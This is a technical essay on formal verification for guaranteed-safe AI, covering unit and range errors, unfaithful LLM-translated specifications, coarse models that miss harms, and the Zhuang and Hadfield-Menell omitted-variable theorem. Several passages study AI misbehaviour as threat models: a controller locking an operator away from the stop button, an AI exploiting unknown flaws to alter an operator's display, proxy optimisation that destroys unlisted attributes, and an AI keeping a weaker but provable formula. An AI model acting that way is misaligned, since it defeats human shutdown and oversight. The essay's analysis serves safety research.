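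According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required thruster impulses in newton-seconds, but ground software wrote them to a file in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each thruster firing by that factor. The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators had expected, and the small errors built up during the nine-month journey.

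The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its first closest approach. In the final week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival to as little as 110. They believed the spacecraft could survive at 80 kilometres, but when investigators repeated the calculation with corrected impulses, they got an altitude of 57 kilometres.

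A proof that the spacecraft would stay above 80 kilometres could have used the misread numbers in this file and still been valid, because every later step could have been correct. A checker that tracked only dimensions would have missed the error, since pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse. A checker that tracked units could have caught it, but only if the first program had passed unit labels to the second along with the numbers.

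The navigation team noticed anomalies in April, within about a week of starting to use the files. It could directly measure changes in speed only along the line between the spacecraft and the Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. Meanwhile, onboard software was calculating the effects of the same firings in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know about these results until long after launch. NASA's board thought that an early comparison with the tracking data might have revealed the error. Engineers can make such comparisons even when their programming language has no unit types.

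### Ariane 501

A range mismatch destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the inquiry board set up by the European and French space agencies (ESA and CNES), traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

One routine converted a value called "horizontal bias" from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. On Ariane 4 it could not reach the limit while the routine ran, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large to convert. The unit's processor shut down, as its specification required after any software exception. The backup unit ran the same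 software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

The failed unit then caused a mismatch of meaning by sending diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which used the data as flight measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The conversion was unnecessary at that point in the flight. It belonged to a routine that aligned the sensors before launch, and on Ariane 4 the routine kept running after lift-off so that crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The routine was also designed for a stationary rocket, so in flight it treated the rocket's movements as sensor errors.

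Engineers had found seven variables that could cause an overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and because they believed that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the unit's tests did not check whether it was still true on Ariane 5.

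### Interface contracts

An *interface contract* states what one component requires from another and what it guarantees in return. Leavens, Baker and Ruby, in *Preliminary Design of JML*, describe a language for writing such contracts in Java programs. A *precondition* must hold before a piece of code runs, and a *postcondition* must hold afterwards. For the Ariane conversion, the precondition would be:

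−32,768 ≤ horizontal bias ≤ 32,767

Anyone reusing the code on Ariane 5 would then have had to show that the new trajectory satisfies this condition. The inquiry board similarly recommended that mission-critical equipment come with a statement of the restrictions on its use, and that reviewers look for implicit assumptions about the values the equipment supplies. ESA promised in *Ariane 501* (1996) to test the unit's electronics with simulations of real trajectories.

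Contracts can fail when developers do not follow them or when the requirements are incomplete. The Mars Climate Orbiter had a written interface specification that required the correct unit, but the developers did not follow it, and NASA's board found no sign of end-to-end tests that would have exposed the error. On Ariane, a verifier could not have proved the precondition because the requirements omitted the trajectory.

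Checking a precondition while the system runs also leaves open what the system should do when the precondition is false. Ariane's computer detected the overflow, but the shutdown that followed caused the loss of the rocket. ESA and CNES recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data instead of stopping.

### Frames of reference and real-world types

Two numbers can have the same unit and range but different frames of reference. The earlier calculation for a robot striking a worker's chest gave a limit of 0.63 metres a second for their closing speed. Suppose the robot's controller measures speed relative to the floor. If the arm moves at 0.63 metres a second towards a worker who is walking towards it at 1 metre a second, the controller's measurement still satisfies the condition "speed at most 0.63 m/s". But the closing speed is 1.63 metres a second, and the peak force in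 the same spring model is about 730 newtons instead of the intended 280.

Types can cover this case if they record the frame of reference as well as the unit. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) type-checks frames of reference in robot software. Such a checker could reject a comparison between a speed relative to the floor and a limit on speed relative to a person, if both are labelled correctly.

*Real-world types* extend the idea to other facts about what a variable represents. The engineer records the relevant features of the real object or quantity and how the computer's value relates to it, including unavoidable differences between the two. A checker then looks for operations that conflict with this information. For the workshop, the record for *c* might include the gas, the unit, the zero point, and the sensor's location and error. A program that compares a carbon dioxide reading with the carbon monoxide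 limit would fail the check, even though both numbers are in ppm.

A prototype for Java found previously unrecognised errors of this kind in several existing systems. This shows that such mistakes can survive in working software, but not how common they are. Adding the information also takes effort, although software can generate part of it.

Real-world types let a computer check some of the content of a designation, but people still have to supply that content correctly. The variable *o* has no unit or frame, only the values true and false. Suppose its value comes from a door system that counts somebody as present from when they scan a badge on entry until they scan it again on leaving. The system misses a visitor who follows a colleague through the door without scanning. If the engineers label *o* "somebody is in the room", the checker accepts the label. The checker can find a conflict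 with the specification only if they label it "somebody has scanned in and not scanned out".

### Specifications translated by language models

Using a language model to translate an English requirement into a logical formula can introduce another mismatch in meaning. Three properties of the resulting formula are easy to confuse. It *type-checks* if it is well formed and uses its variables consistently. It is *provable* if the verifier can derive it from the world model. It is *faithful* if it requires what the requirement's writer meant. Software can check the first two without information about the writer's intentions.

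The table gives five possible translations of the sentence "Carbon monoxide must stay within the limit whenever somebody is in the workshop" and tests them on two trajectories. In trajectory A, which is acceptable, a worker breathes air at 20 ppm and leaves, and the gas then reaches 50 ppm in the empty room. In trajectory B, which is unacceptable, a worker spends an hour at 60 ppm, and then the gas clears and the worker leaves. "Eventually" means now or at some later time.

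| Formula | A (should be true) | B (should be false) |
|---|---|---|
| always (if *o* then *c* ≤ 35) | True | False |
| if (always *o*) then (always *c* ≤ 35) | True | True |
| always (*o* and *c* ≤ 35) | False | False |
| always (if *o* then eventually *c* ≤ 35) | True | True |
| always (if *o* then *c* ≤ 40) | True | False |

All five formulas type-check when they use plain numbers, but only the first is faithful. The second differs from the first only in where "always" applies. Suppose that, in the world model, the room is empty for at least a minute every night. "Always *o*" is then false on every trajectory that lasts a day, so the whole formula is true, and the verifier can prove it even for a controller that never opens the vent.

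A successful proof is weak evidence that a translation is faithful, and may even be evidence against it, because a formula that demands less is often easier to prove. If an AI system produces many translations and keeps whichever one it can prove, it may discard the correct formula and keep a weaker one.

This matters for ARIA's programme, which aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. Ammann describes a database that could require a proof before accepting a statement. Every stored theorem would then be true, provided the proof checker is correct and the axioms are true. The second formula in the table could enter such a database as a true theorem. The thesis also calls for tools that help people audit specifications by showing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and for ways to convince outsiders that a proof is about the right system.

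Several tests can expose an unfaithful formula:

- *Removing the limit.* The verifier replaces "*c* ≤ 35" with a condition that is always false and tries the proof again. The second formula remains provable, which shows that the gas limit plays no part in its proof.
- *Trying a bad controller.* The engineers submit a controller that lets the gas reach 200 ppm during every shift and clears it each evening. The fourth formula accepts this controller, so it is too weak.
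- *Labelling examples.* People decide whether particular trajectories are acceptable, and the computer compares their answers with each formula, as in the table.
- *Comparing translations.* Two language models translate the sentence independently, and the verifier tries to prove that the formulas are equivalent. If they differ, it can look for a trajectory on which one is true and the other false, and a person can decide which is right.
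- *Translating back.* Another model turns the formula into English, and the author compares the result with the original sentence.

These tests find different mistakes. Removing the limit does not reveal the mistake in the fourth formula, because the proof still depends on the gas eventually falling. Comparing translations misses any error that both models make, and shared errors are likely when the English sentence is ambiguous. Translating the formula back into English can hide an error if the second model writes the usual wording of a safety rule instead of describing the formula it was given.

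The last formula in the table passes both labelled examples although its limit is in the wrong unit. The engineers need an example between the correct limit and the wrong one to expose the error, such as a worker breathing air at 37 ppm. Whoever labels that example has to know that the 40 in the original table was in milligrams.

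## Harms the model's variables cannot distinguish

A variable can have the right unit, zero point and meaning and still be too coarse. For example, the workshop's average concentration *c* cannot show whether there is a pocket of gas.

### When a coarse model can express a harm

An *abstraction map* is a function that sends each detailed state to the coarse state representing it. Let *D* be the set of detailed states, α the abstraction map, and *H* the set of detailed states in which the harm occurs. The coarse model can express the harm exactly when, for all *d* and *d*′ in *D*:

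if α(*d*) = α(*d*′), then *d* and *d*′ are either both in *H* or both outside it

The condition is necessary because a predicate on coarse states has the same truth value for any two detailed states that share a coarse state. It is also sufficient, because engineers can then write a predicate that is true of exactly the coarse states that represent harmful detailed states. For harms that develop over time, the same condition applies to trajectories.

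When the condition fails, engineers have two fallbacks:

- The *cautious rule* forbids every coarse state that might contain the harm, because at least one of its detailed states is in *H*.
- The *permissive rule* forbids only the coarse states that must contain the harm, because all of their detailed states are in *H*.

A system that obeys the cautious rule never enters a harmful state, but the rule also forbids some harmless states. The permissive rule forbids only harmful states, but a system can obey it and still cause the harm. The two rules are identical exactly when the coarse model's variables can distinguish harmful states from harmless ones.

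The two-valued variable from earlier is "low" up to 35 ppm and "high" above it. If the engineers want to enforce a ceiling of 200 ppm, rooms at 40 ppm and at 250 ppm are both "high". The cautious rule forbids "high", so it rules out the room at 40 ppm, while the permissive rule forbids nothing and therefore allows 250 ppm.

### A pocket of gas at the workbench

Suppose the workshop's average concentration is 20 ppm, which the specification permits. The room's 100 cubic metres then contain 2 litres of carbon monoxide. If all of it gathers in the 5 cubic metres around the workbench, the concentration there is 100 × 20 / 5 = 400 ppm, twice the recommended ceiling. The coarse state is the same as it would be if the gas were spread evenly at 20 ppm.

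Let the harm be a concentration above 35 ppm in any pocket of 5 cubic metres. In the worst case, one pocket holds all the gas and its concentration is 20 times the average, *c*. The cautious rule therefore requires 20*c* ≤ 35, so *c* can be at most 1.75 ppm.

The permissive rule for this harm is *c* ≤ 35, which is the workshop's original specification. If the average is above 35, at least one of the room's twenty pockets must be above 35 too. If the average is 35 or lower, the gas might be evenly spread, with no pocket above 35. The specification's protection against pockets comes entirely from the assumption that the gas mixes evenly and instantly.

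The cautious limit also depends on the size of the pocket. It is 0.35 ppm for a pocket of 1 cubic metre and approaches zero as the pocket shrinks, so somebody has to decide the smallest pocket that matters to a person's breathing.

### When caution permits nothing

An action is permitted in a state if every next state the model allows is acceptable and itself has a permitted action. At the largest leak in the workshop model, the room settles at 30 ppm with the vent open, and the concentration rises without bound with the vent shut, so neither action can keep the average within the 1.75 ppm limit. A verifier would have to reject every controller, including one that never shuts the vent. To meet the limit, the vent would need about 17 times its airflow.

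This rejection shows the engineers that the average cannot support the guarantee they wanted. They could give the controller another action, such as switching off the heater, or they could install a fan and add the assumption that no pocket is ever more than a sixth above the average. Under that assumption, a room that settles at 30 ppm would have no pocket above 35 ppm, but someone would have to test the fan with the furniture in place.

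More variables also help. If the model divides the room into twenty zones of 5 cubic metres, each with its own concentration, it can represent gas that collects in one zone. A pocket that straddles two zones can still reach 35 ppm while each zone averages 17.5 ppm. The cautious limit for such pockets is therefore 17.5 ppm per zone, ten times the limit for a single average over the whole room.

### Time steps, groups of people and missing quantities

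Harm can also occur between a model's time steps. Suppose the model records the concentration every 15 minutes, and somebody briefly runs a petrol engine just after one time step. The room reaches 400 ppm, and the open vent brings it below 3 ppm before the next time step. "Always" covers only the recorded states, so the formula is still true.

A cautious rule for the time between actions needs a bound on how fast the quantity can change. With the vent shut, the heater can raise the concentration by 10 ppm a minute. If the controller acts every *n* minutes, it may shut the vent only when the reading is at most 35 − 10*n* ppm. With one-minute steps, the highest allowed reading is 25 ppm. With steps of three and a half minutes it is zero, so in practice the vent must stay open.

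An average over people hides harm just as an average over space does. If twenty workers have an average exposure of 35 ppm, one may have been exposed to 700 ppm and the rest to nothing. To ensure that no individual is exposed to more than 35 ppm, the average would again have to be at most 1.75 ppm. The proposed limits on robot contact have a milder version of this problem, because they are set for a mixed workforce and protect women less than men.

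Both fallbacks become useless if the model has no variable for a relevant quantity. Suppose solvent fumes can reach a harmful level whatever the values of *c* and *v*. Harm is then possible but not certain in every coarse state with somebody in the room. The cautious rule therefore keeps everybody out of the workshop, and the permissive rule forbids nothing.

A controller that saves heat can make the fumes worse, and the model has no variable for them. On a day when the heater does not leak, *c* stays at zero, so the controller that opens the vent at 20 ppm never opens it, and the fumes build up until evening.

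### The omitted-variable theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective eventually leaves people as badly off as one cares to name. Their model has five main assumptions:

- A state *s* gives a value to each of *L* attributes of the world, and people's utility *U*(*s*) rises strictly with every attribute.
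- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises strictly with every attribute.
- Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *b*ᵢ.
- The AI system's objective, the proxy, rises strictly with *J* of the attributes and ignores the rest, where *J* is less than *L*.
- The system changes the state gradually and eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is none.

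Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

The second theorem concerns how bad this is for people. If the set of feasible states with utility at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*, then under any incomplete proxy utility eventually falls to any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Compactness roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. It fails if, for example, the system can trade clean air for warmth without limit and the extra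 warmth always makes up for the loss.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes may add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, so utility is 16. A system that optimises only revenue and quality, as a proxy for utility, can first raise utility to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then lowers utility to about 14, with revenue and quality at 7.1 and the others at 0. People who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

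The example does not show unlimited loss, because the system has no reason to push the diversity score below zero. A negative score has a positive square, so it would use up resources. The assumption that *C* rises with every attribute holds here only for positive values.

That assumption, that once resources are fully used every gain in one attribute requires a loss in another, is also the easiest to dispute in general. But replacing a cracked heater improves both the warmth and the air, and an optimiser that found such improvements would also improve attributes nobody had listed. The theorem assumes that these improvements run out, which is plausible for a system that optimises indefinitely but less so for one that stops after a modest task.

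Another objection is that a safety specification is not an objective to maximise, at least if a system can satisfy it completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues want. But the heat-saving controller still has an open-ended goal, and "*c* ≤ 35" does not stop it from cutting off the fumes' only way out to save heat.

The size of the loss depends on the minimum *b*ᵢ. If the omitted attribute is the colour of a lamp, its worst value hardly matters. The theorem implies a large loss only when an omitted attribute can become very bad, and such attributes are difficult to identify in advance.

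One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to require the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. A suitable proxy then agrees with true utility on all the states the system can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this requirement is hard to enforce when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown.

The other remedy lets people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. In the worst case, the system destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next review. Switching it off immediately therefore has the best guaranteed outcome, but it yields no benefit, just as the limit of 1.75 ppm permits nothing useful.

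To do better, the authors assume an *efficient* system, which reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to increase listed ones. People can then list the attributes that currently give them the most utility per unit of resources, and revise the list as the state changes. Utility is sure to rise if the system acts slowly enough between reviews and the listed attributes matter strictly more than the others. But the model applies only if people observe the whole state, and workers who have not noticed the fumes would not list them.

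Even a complete list of variables is not enough if the proxy reward weights them wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes such a case in a theorem. The proxy is correct everywhere except at one intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it adds a reward one-twentieth as large as the goal's. After reaching the goal, the system must spend a very long time in an ordinary state that earns little. The system therefore earns the most proxy reward by staying at the intermediate state forever.

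### Where verified software failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides direct evidence of what proofs about software leave out. The team examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each runs a service on several computers that must keep their data consistent. The team found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks.

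| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied the same update twice because its algorithm assumed a reliable network |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries caused the tools to accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated the condition that led to it, so it could never fail |
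| Distributed protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

The protocols are the hardest part to get right, and mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the absence of any here is strong evidence that the proofs worked. The failures were in a few hundred lines of code that connected the verified parts to everything else. Nine of the 11 bugs in this shim layer made servers crash or hang.

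A crash in Verdi illustrates the expressibility condition. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory (working space for function calls) while building a list of the requests the first had missed. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof had no variable for stack memory, so a server about to crash and a healthy one were in the same state. The team's own testing toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs but missed this one for a similar reason, because the program used stack memory implicitly.

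The second specification bug was an omission in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the system to filter out duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it stopped filtering them, and the proof still succeeded. The developers replied that they already knew about the omission. The study covers only three systems and excludes bugs in operating systems, hardware and the core verifiers.

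A test from 2026 had a similar result. AI agents had written a compression library and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent ran the library on 105 million generated inputs over a weekend. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one bug in a part that nobody had verified and another in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

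### Hardware side effects

Most software proofs idealise the physical machine that runs the software. They usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in an effect called Rowhammer, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can change the contents of neighbouring rows. Spectre attacks exploit processors that start work before they know whether they will need it. The processor discards the unneeded results, but the work still affects the processor's timing, which can reveal secret data. A model without variables for timing cannot distinguish a program that leaks a password through timing from one that keeps it secret.

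Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. They point to a proposed hierarchy of specifications that extends down to sensors, memory and processors, with proofs based on physics. Current work is far more limited. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) covers code written in a style that protects against timing leaks, but proves only that the code computes the right results.

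Engineers can add some of the missing variables. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor meets a contract covering both what its instructions compute and what information they leak. The proof still relies on a simplified model of the memory system and a model of the outside world. Rowhammer, in which memory changes without being written to, would violate the memory model, so a leakage contract does not automatically cover it. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) notes that every proof about a real artefact relies on unproven assumptions, such as that the processor follows its official specification.

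### Must the model contain every unknown flaw?

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a world model of a computer would have to include every undiscovered software flaw. For example, an operator might want a screen that reliably shows which program is running. An AI system might exploit an unknown flaw to change the display, and a world model that omits this flaw would classify the action as harmless.

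The usual answer is *over-approximation*, which means using a model that allows at least everything that can really happen. Engineers can assume that any unverified program may do anything to the data it can reach, and reject every action that could be unsafe under this assumption. They then don't need to list the flaws or prove that the whole computer is free of them, because the guarantee concerns particular actions.

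In this approach, "the data it can reach" depends on an assumption about the hardware that Rowhammer can violate. The approach may also be too restrictive. Nearly everything useful on an ordinary computer involves unverified software, so if the model treats all of it as potentially hostile, the AI system may have no permitted action.

Making proofs easier to produce would reduce this problem, because engineers could replace "may do anything" with a precise description of each program they verify. Verifying one small operating-system kernel, seL4, took about twenty person-years. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and its partner Theorem, used an AI agent to write proofs for 239 entry points in 123 software libraries. Each proof shows that a test program never crashes on inputs below 64 megabytes.

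Lim and colleagues object that each test program uses its library in only one way. In their example, the test opens a file-like object, reads from it once and closes it. The proof succeeds, even though any program that reads twice can access memory beyond the end of the data. They propose test programs that cover every legal sequence of calls. Proofs with these programs are harder, so they have published them for 29 libraries as challenges. The effort required for proof is therefore falling faster than the effort required for a complete specification. Even a complete specification would rely on a model of the processor and operating system.

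The usual way to write an over-approximation is with *nondeterminism*, where the model lists possibilities without assigning them probabilities, as the workshop model does for people entering and leaving. A proof about the model doesn't cover possibilities missing from the list. The workshop proof therefore doesn't cover a leak above the assumed maximum, or the solvent fumes, since the model has no variable for them.

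Run-time monitoring, like the workshop alarm for an unexpectedly fast rise in gas, can catch some of these omissions. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an automated vehicle has a backup system with a smaller specification and a model that makes weaker assumptions. Monitoring misses violations that leave no trace in the sensor data, and it also fails when the harm is complete before the backup can act, as when a password is stolen.

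The monitor also needs a trustworthy implementation. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that verifies monitor code. The verification assumes the compiler is correct, and users must ensure that the functions a monitor calls satisfy the proof's assumptions.

### Looking for missing variables

Researchers are trying to detect missing variables before they cause harm, and much of this work concerns world models that AI systems learn from data. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) gives two conditions for such a model to be adequate. It must recover all information about the state from the observations, and its predictions must match what it would infer from observations after the real change. A model that met the first condition could express every harm defined on that state, but someone would still have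 to choose what the state includes.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*) tested a robot that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passed 72 °C. The robot's safety controller succeeded in all 20 trials when it used a model learned from ordinary and infrared images, but failed in 85 per cent of trials when the model was learned from ordinary images alone, because those images contained little information about temperature.

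The team proposes a test based on mutual information, the measure used earlier for the override lever. The test estimates what share of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes. Ordinary images removed about 22 per cent and infrared images 80 per cent. A classifier using ordinary images was still right 87 per cent of the time, so its accuracy was a misleading guide to how much the images revealed about safety.

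In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Ordinary images showed a spill only after it had happened, and the model rated more than half of the movements that caused a spill as unlikely to cause one. Kim and colleagues reduced both problems by using extra sensors during training and by making the controller more cautious, which made it somewhat less useful. Their tests need examples labelled safe or unsafe, so they can show that the model lacks a variable for a known harm but cannot reveal a harm that nobody has labelled.

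Even without such labels, prediction errors can be evidence that a model is missing something, but they do not identify what is missing. *ALDER* (2026) added learned corrections to equations that predicted poorly. The corrections helped when an equation lacked a term, but not when the system had a hidden state.

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether AI agents could work out which variables a model needs. The agents investigated 80 simulated systems, some with hidden quantities, by running experiments on a limited budget. They then predicted the results of new interventions, unfamiliar conditions and longer runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved 17 to 24 each. Finding the variables was only part of the difficulty, since four agents that repeated 18 of the systems with every hidden state recorded still failed in 55 of 72 attempts.

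Of the 230 final models that passed the tests, 25 had a different number of hidden states from the true system. Accurate prediction therefore does not show that a model has the right variables. This matters most when a missing variable harms people without affecting anything the model tracks. A model of *c*, *o* and *v* could predict every reading in the workshop for years while solvent fumes made the workers ill. The model does not record the workers' headaches, which would probably be the first evidence of the missing variable.

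## Which safety properties survive a change in level of detail

A model with one average gas concentration is much easier for a verifier to check than one with a separate concentration for each of twenty zones. But workers breathe the air in a particular zone, so a proof in the coarse model is useful only if its conclusion also holds in the detailed one. Whether it does depends on how the two models are related and on the kind of property proved.

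### Simulation, bisimulation and sound abstraction

Write *d* → *d*′ if the detailed model allows a step from state *d* to state *d*′, and *a* ⇒ *a*′ if the coarse model allows a step from *a* to *a*′. The abstraction map α sends each detailed state to its coarse state. The coarse model is a *sound abstraction* of the detailed one if α sends every starting state to a starting state and:

whenever *d* → *d*′, also α(*d*) ⇒ α(*d*′)

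The coarse model may allow further steps that match nothing in the detailed one.

*Simulation* is a similar relation that does not need a fixed map. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues describe it as a game in *Alternating Refinement Relations*. One player takes a step in the detailed model, and the other must answer with a step in the coarse model that leads to a state with the same observable features. If the second player can always answer, the coarse model *simulates* the detailed one. In *bisimulation*, the first player may choose either model at each turn, and the second must answer with a matching step in the other.

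Dalrymple and colleagues give a version with probabilities in a footnote. The detailed model is a function *f* : *X* → Δ*X*, the coarse model is a function *g* : *A* → Δ*A*, and a relation *a* : *X* → 𝒫*A* gives the coarse states that may represent each detailed state. The abstraction is sound if:

*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*

The functions fit together only when the formula is read from left to right, so that *f* ∘ *a* means "first *f*, then *a*". Any result of taking a detailed step and then looking up the coarse state must also be a possible result of looking up the coarse state first and then taking a coarse step.

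### Why "never bad" carries over

Let "bad" be a predicate on detailed states and "BAD" a predicate on coarse states. Suppose the verifier has proved that no coarse trajectory reaches a BAD state. The detailed model then never reaches a bad state, for the following reasons:

1. Take any detailed trajectory *d*₀ → *d*₁ → … → *d*ₙ.
2. By soundness, α(*d*₀) ⇒ α(*d*₁) ⇒ … ⇒ α(*d*ₙ) is a coarse trajectory.
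3. By the verifier's proof, none of these coarse states is BAD.
4. Every bad detailed state has a BAD coarse state, so none of *d*₀, …, *d*ₙ is bad.

Soundness justifies the first three lines of the proof above, but the fourth depends on how α treats the predicate. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues require each basic condition in the specification to *respect* the map, meaning that it has the same truth value in any two detailed states that share a coarse state. This is the condition given earlier for expressing a harm in a coarse model. The proof needs only half of this condition, and the cautious rule satisfies that half by forbidding every coarse state that might contain the harm. Under the permissive rule the fourth line fails, because a room that averages 20 ppm can contain a pocket at 400 ppm without being BAD.

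Clarke and colleagues prove the same result for a family of temporal formulas about all trajectories, including "never bad" and "every alarm eventually leads to an open vent".

### Removing false paths to danger

The result holds in one direction only, so the detailed model may satisfy a specification that the coarse model violates. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If the coarse model merges green and yellow into "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go". The coarse model can therefore stay at "go" forever, although the detailed model always returns to red.

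A similar false alarm can occur in the workshop. Suppose a controller measures *c* every 15 seconds. If *c* is 30 ppm or more, the controller opens the vent until the next reading. Otherwise, it shuts the vent. The vent is shut only when the last reading was below 30 ppm, and *c* then rises by at most 2.5 ppm before the next reading, so it never passes 32.5 ppm. When the vent is open and *c* is 30 ppm or more, *c* cannot rise. A room that starts below 20 ppm therefore always stays within the 35 ppm limit.

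Now suppose that the coarse model records the vent's position and one of three bands: below 20 ppm, 20 to 35 ppm, and above 35 ppm. The verifier finds this path to danger:

(below 20, shut) ⇒ (20 to 35, shut) ⇒ (above 35, open)

The second step exists because a room at 34 ppm with the vent shut can reach 36.5 ppm. The real controller would never leave the vent shut at 34 ppm, but the coarse model uses the same state for that room as for one at 21 ppm with the vent shut, which does occur.

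*Counterexample-guided refinement* removes such paths automatically:

1. Check the coarse model. If it satisfies the specification, so does the detailed one.
2. Otherwise, replay the path to danger in the detailed model. If a detailed trajectory follows it, report a real error.
3. If the replay gets stuck, split the coarse state where this happened and start again.

In the workshop, gas that starts below 20 ppm is below 22.5 ppm at the next reading. It would have to be above 32.5 ppm at that reading to pass 35 ppm by the one after, so the replay gets stuck in the middle band. Splitting this band at 30 ppm removes the false path. Gas in the lower part with the vent shut reaches at most 32.5 ppm, and the controller then opens the vent. The gas cannot rise from the upper part while the vent is open. The state "30 to 35, shut" still has a step into danger, but no path leads to that state.

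The position of the split matters because a split at 23 ppm would remove the original path but leave a longer one, from below 20 to "20 to 23, shut", then to "23 to 35, shut" and then above 35. Clarke and colleagues reduce this problem by building the first coarse states from the conditions in the program. Here, the controller's test, "is *c* at least 30?", would have supplied the right boundary from the start.

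Finding the coarsest split that removes a false path is computationally hard, so the team uses a faster method that may split more than necessary. They applied it to a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), which two existing tools could not verify. After three refinements, the method found a subtle error in the design. The method assumes that each variable has finitely many values. With a continuous concentration, it may never stop splitting bands.

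### What the operator can do

The extra steps in a sound abstraction cause only false alarms when the specification forbids something, but when it requires something to be *possible*, they can make the specification appear satisfied when it isn't.

Suppose the coarse model records whether the operator is in the building, but not where. An operator beside the stop button can switch the controller off, so a sound abstraction must allow a step from "operator in the building, controller on" to "controller off". If the coarse model counts this step as the operator's choice, the operator can stop the controller whenever they are in the building. In the detailed model, the controller can lock the operator in the storeroom, away from the button. "The operator can always shut it down" is then true in the coarse model and false in the detailed one.

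Alur and colleagues define a relation for such claims, called *alternating simulation*. For the claim "the operator can achieve *P*" to pass from the coarse model to the detailed one, matching states must satisfy two conditions:

- For every move that the operator has in the coarse model, the operator has a corresponding move in the detailed model.
- Whatever everyone else then does in the detailed model, they could have done something in the coarse model that leads to a matching state.

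The coarse model may therefore leave out some of the operator's options, but it must not leave out anything harmful that the controller can do. The storeroom example violates the first condition, because "press the button" has no counterpart behind the locked door. Engineers can repair the model by adding a variable for whether the operator can reach the button.

Alur and colleagues prove that alternating simulation holds exactly when every formula about what the chosen group can enforce carries over. Because the operator's claim includes the word "always", the operator must also keep this ability in every situation that may arise. The coarse model must therefore be a sound abstraction in the ordinary sense too, so that it includes all those situations.

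For finite models, a computer can check in polynomial time whether the relation holds. The check must cover the whole group that the safety property is about, because the relation can hold for each of two people separately and fail for both together. For example, if shutdown requires two keys, the check must cover both keyholders together. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) extends the relation to systems with chance events and shows that the extended relation preserves part of a probabilistic version of the logic.

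### Secrets and averages

Secrecy can fail even when the coarse model allows every trajectory of the detailed one. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*. Someone who sees a 1 learns nothing about *h*, because the program could have output 1 whatever the value of *h*. A more detailed version that always outputs *h* does nothing that the coarse version forbids, yet it reveals the secret.

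*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) calls this the *refinement paradox*, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits an early account to a 1989 paper by Jacob. It arises because secrecy depends on the set of possible trajectories, not on any single one. An output of 1 when *h* = 1 is harmless only if the output could also be 1 when *h* = 0, and the detailed version removes that possibility.

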